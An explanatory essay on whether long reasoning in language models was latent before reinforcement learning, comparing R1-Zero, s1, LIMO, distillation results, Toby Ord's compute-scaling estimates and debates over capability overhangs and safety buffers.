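R1-Zero's answers got longer during training, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model was learning to reconsider its work. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, partly because the model could write longer answers.

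The two companies describe similar training in different terms. OpenAI writes that its training "teaches the model how to think productively", while DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". One of DeepSeek's results supports elicitation, at least for knowledge, though it does not settle where the long reasoning came from. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the base model scored 20.1% and R1-Zero scored 30.3%. Training on maths, code and logic could hardly have taught R1-Zero those facts, so most of the extra answers must have come from pretraining.

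### Asking for steps

The easiest way to get a model to reason is to prompt it to. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench. In one task, Web of Lies, each person in a chain says whether the previous person is lying, and the model must decide whether the last person tells the truth. With a standard prompt containing a few solved examples, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When the examples included the reasoning steps, the score rose smoothly with size, from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest.

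The scaling curve went from flat to steep without any change to the weights. The examples showed the models a method, but the smallest model got the same examples and still guessed. The larger models must already have had most of the ability, and a little prompting was enough to bring it out.

Prompting did not produce reasoning like R1's, though. DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems and generated an average of 711 tokens on each, while R1 solved 61.8% and averaged 8,793 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

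Giving GPT-4o more computation did not close the gap. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and submits its most common answer. Voting over 16 answers used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME24, voting over 64 answers raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. As *DeepSeek-R1* points out, separate attempts can't correct or build on one another.

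Voting also discards any right answer that is rarer than a wrong one. GPT-4o may have produced many more right answers than it submitted, as base models did in the pass@k experiments, but picking them out would have required a way to check answers.

### About a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn a chat model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, an early reasoning model, write an answer and a reasoning trace for each. The trace is the full text of the model's reasoning, including its false starts. They removed questions with formatting errors and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

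Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model had solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME24 before the fine-tuning, and it solved 15 afterward. The researchers then kept the model from ending its reasoning too soon by deleting the end-of-reasoning marker and adding the word "Wait". With this method, which they call budget forcing, the model solved 17. Further repetition did not help and could send the model into a loop.

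*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same chat model and trained it on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions, with solutions written by people and by several models, including R1. Accuracy on AIME24 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score is lower than the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues report for the same model because *LIMO* averaged 16 answers per problem. Averaging is more reliable than a single pass on a test of only 30 problems.

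Both groups conclude that the ability was latent. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" what it learned. Ye and colleagues argue that a few good examples are enough if a model has the relevant knowledge and room to write out long solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the 1,000 examples in *s1*.

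Some details of the experiments support them:

- An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* training set to be correct. The model improved anyway, so it was probably learning a way of working more than particular solutions.
- Ye and colleagues also trained the model on R1's solutions to 500 of the easiest problems in MATH. It then scored about 35% on AIME24, roughly twice its original score, although those problems contain little of the maths that AIME requires.
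- Training on 100,000 ordinary maths solutions, without long reasoning, lowered the AIME24 score from 16.5% to 6.5%. More worked maths was evidently not what the model needed.

But a small number of examples can contain a lot of information. The maths solutions that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. If the 817 solutions in *LIMO* were about as long, they contained about 5 million tokens in total. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rewards carried at most about one bit each. The two methods could therefore have supplied similar amounts of information.

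The choice of examples also mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 of their questions picked at random, it scored 36.7% on AIME24, compared with 50.0% for the selected set. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 processor-hours and gave a score of 53.3%, one more correct answer than with the selected set. Repeating the result with 1,000 examples requires either the published set or a large pool to select from, and the work of selecting them should count as part of the effort needed to extract the capability.

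### Copying R1 or practising alone

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well from its own attempts as from R1's answers. It ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step. It also fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning traces that R1 had produced partway through its training. The fine-tuning is distillation, but the student trained on the teacher's text, without the soft targets used for the digit classifier.

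The next table compares both results with those of other models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The two DeepSeek models started from the base version and the others from the chat version, and the tests varied slightly, so small differences between results mean little.

| Training | Score on AIME24 |
|---|---|
| Chat version, no further training | 16.5% or 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, over 5 million attempts | 47.0% |
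| 1,000 traces from Gemini | 50.0% |
| 817 selected solutions | 57.1% |
| 17,000 traces from R1 (Bespoke-32B) | 63.3% |
| About 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6% |

Distillation also scored higher than reinforcement learning on science questions (62.1% to 55.0%) and programming (57.2% to 40.2%). DeepSeek concludes that a small model may never match a distilled one through reinforcement learning alone, even with enormous computing power.

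This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has. If the ability to score 72.6% was latent in Qwen2.5-32B, more than 5 million attempts failed to bring it out. That is possible, since reinforcement learning also failed to unlock some of the password-locked models, whose skills were certainly there. Alternatively, R1's traces may have taught the smaller model methods that it would not have found by itself. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many, and may have discovered methods that the smaller model could not.

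Training seems to have both elicited existing capabilities and taught new ones. About a thousand traces account for most of the improvement, which looks like elicitation. The rise from around 55% to 73% took hundreds of times more traces, which looks more like teaching. However, the traces came from different teacher models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match 800,000. They later produced a second version of their model, using R1's traces instead of Gemini's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

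Reinforcement learning doesn't always need many problems either. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 selected problems worked as well as training on the full set of 8,523. But the model makes many attempts at each problem, so the number of problems is a poor measure of how much computation went into learning.

### Cheap afterwards, expensive beforehand

The main objection to treating *s1* and *LIMO* as proof of latency is that their training examples came at least partly from models that had already been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Users had been asking models for written steps since 2022, but they did not get long reasoning in which a model reliably corrected its own mistakes until companies trained models this way. Other models could then learn to reason like this from those models' traces with little training. Gemini Flash Thinking wrote all the traces in *s1*. R1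 wrote some of the solutions in *LIMO* and also helped to select the problems.

In *s1*, therefore, 7 processor-hours were enough to pass on a way of reasoning that somebody else had already found. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 processor-hours, around 14,000 times as many, on a slightly different chip. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of that training at $202,000, and of the whole process from the base model to R1 at $294,000. Neither figure covers the approaches that failed. DeepSeek had tried smaller models, rewards for individual steps, and a tree search like AlphaZero's before it settled on its method.

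A capability that is easy to extract once reasoning models exist may have been hard to extract before. A person with only a chat model in 2023 had neither the reasoning traces nor a model that could write them. The same problem arose with the network that learned to add, where 22 bits were enough to reveal its hidden circuit, but researchers had to study the finished network to know which 22 bits.

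The reply is that the base model already had to be nearly able to reason well. Ye and colleagues also used their 817 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B, an older chat model of the same size and design but with less maths and code in its pretraining. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for the newer one. Both were trained on the same traces, so most of the difference must come from what they had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models' answers got longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

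The objection and the reply can both be correct, because one is about people and the other is about weights. Qwen2.5-32B's weights were the same before and after anyone wrote suitable traces for it. If 1,000 traces bring out an ability, it was latent relative to a budget that includes those traces, even before they existed. But this doesn't mean anyone could have used the ability then or known about it.

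The base model may also have learned from reasoning models during pretraining. DeepSeek says that its base model's training data included many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, as well as a large amount of text containing reasoning, though it did not add such material deliberately. If some of those answers came from o1, the base model's readiness would come partly from earlier reinforcement learning.

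To check whether reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without traces from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the chat version, so such traces are not necessary for improvement. The result also shows that size was not the only reason DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model had failed. Qwen2-Math was specialised in maths, which probably made it readier for reinforcement learning. The trained model still scored far below R1, and comparing it with the chat version does not show what the base model could do.

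Whether long reasoning was latent therefore depends on how much prompting or training is allowed to bring it out. Ordinary prompts and voting did not bring it out in GPT-4o. Training on about a thousand traces from a model that could already reason brought out much of it in Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's base model reached R1-Zero's level without any traces, but the millions of attempts it made during training may have taught it part of the ability.

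### Better reasoning or more of it

Reasoning models differ from chat models in both how they think and how long they think. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to separate the two by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6, a chat model, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did somewhat better on AIME problems. A much larger gain came from answers about 30 times longer.

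Ord's general rule for this kind of test is that 100 times more computing per answer raises a score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Thirty times more computing is about 1.5 tenfold increases, so it would add around 44 points.

This seems to favour latency. If most of the improvement comes from writing more, training may have had to change only how readily the model continues, checks its work and starts again. But chat models improve little with extra tokens, as the voting results show, and DeepSeek's smaller models only repeated themselves when their answers grew longer. Using 10,000 tokens productively is a skill, and most of the gain appears only when training and longer answers are combined, so it cannot be divided uniquely between them. Ord acknowledges this link, writing that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the productive use of longer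 reasoning.

Ord then compares how quickly the two kinds of computing pay off. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, half the improvement that 100 times more thinking produced. To match the effect of multiplying thinking time by *m*, a developer must therefore multiply reinforcement-learning compute by about

m²

Giving a model roughly ten times as much training raises its score as much as letting it think three times as long. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's later model o3 fits this pattern, since it used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

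Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first because developers started with so little of it. Let *r* be its cost as a fraction of the cost of pretraining. Multiplying it by ten then multiplies the total cost of training by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The total rises by about 9% with r = 0.01, Ord's rough figure for the first reasoning models, and 5.5-fold with r = 1. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its model Grok 4 had reached r = 1, with as much computing used for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

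These estimates come from a few published charts, mostly covering OpenAI's models and a single maths competition. Developers usually keep their reinforcement-learning budgets secret. There is no good basis for extending Ord's figures to the models of late 2026, whose developers may have found more efficient methods.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a way to compare gains from very different techniques. They estimate how much more pretraining compute a developer would need to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with the technique as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

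C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3's training had used 20 times as much compute. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. The table shows this estimate and three others from the paper.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
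|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for written steps | More than 9 | None | 10 times as much |
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing from 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the estimates are minimums, because researchers had tested only a few sizes of model. Each gain also applies only to the tests it was measured on, since giving a model a calculator, for example, does not make it better at history.

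The estimates measure the size and cost of a gain, but not whether the ability was latent. For example, a calculator does part of the work itself, and explanations from a larger model may teach the smaller one something new. The one-time cost of using those explanations includes the fine-tuning but not the larger model's training, and *s1* makes the same omission. Prompting for steps is the clearest case of elicitation in the table, since it changes no weights and adds no tools.

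The first reasoning models fit the general pattern of small one-time costs. If reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training, as Ord supposes, most of the expense came later, each time someone used the model.

### Whether another jump is waiting

An overhang consists of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet brought out. If there is a large one, the next jump could come quickly and cheaply in models already in circulation.

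Davidson and colleagues predicted in December 2023, nine months before o1, that cheap techniques would keep improving models. They observed that researchers kept refining and combining earlier techniques, and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. Aschenbrenner similarly forecast in 2024 that "unhobbling" would be one of the main sources of future progress. The release of o1 fits both predictions.

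Supporters also point out that failing to think of the next technique is weak evidence that none exists. Few users of GPT-4 in 2023 could have described how to train a reasoning model, even though the ingredients were available. Some go further and argue that larger models and new techniques depend on each other. Nobody would have tried to make GPT-2 operate a computer, because it was plainly too weak. On this view, each new generation of models creates its own overhang of abilities, which may stay hidden until someone designs training for them. In the meantime, the new model may look like a disappointing return on a larger pretraining run.

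Ord disagrees, at least about reinforcement learning. The gains up to 2025 came from increasing the compute used for it about a million times while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another increase of that size would multiply the total cost by about a million, which no one can afford. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps after GPT-5, with later progress relying mainly on longer and more expensive thinking.

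Other sceptics doubt that current models have much latent capability. When a model fails to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, they attribute the failure to a lack of ability rather than poor prompting. A detailed prompt that does help may do so by supplying the user's own insight into the problem. Others reject the premise that long reasoning was latent before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning created new skills in game-playing programs, and companies invest so heavily in it that they presumably expect it to do more than elicit existing skills. If it also created long reasoning, o1 is not evidence of an overhang.

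One way to test for an overhang is to see whether the best new methods bring an old model up to the level of newer ones. The experiments in *s1* and *LIMO* come close to this. After training on about a thousand examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 50.0% on AIME24 in *s1* and 57.1% in *LIMO*, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 44.6%. On PhD-level science questions it still trailed o1-preview, scoring at most 66.7% against 73.3%. So the older model had a lot of unused ability in maths and less in science, but the researchers needed traces from newer models to bring it out.

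This makes it more plausible that existing models could improve suddenly once a stronger model can write examples for them. It is much weaker evidence that someone could produce the next jump cheaply without such a model. Larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning and better elicitation could all have contributed to the rapid progress of 2026, and developers do not publish enough to separate their effects, so that progress doesn't settle the dispute either.

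Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach the level they consider dangerous. Developers testing a model before release can measure only what current methods bring out, and people who have access to it later may have better methods. The recommendation does not depend on the size of the overhang.
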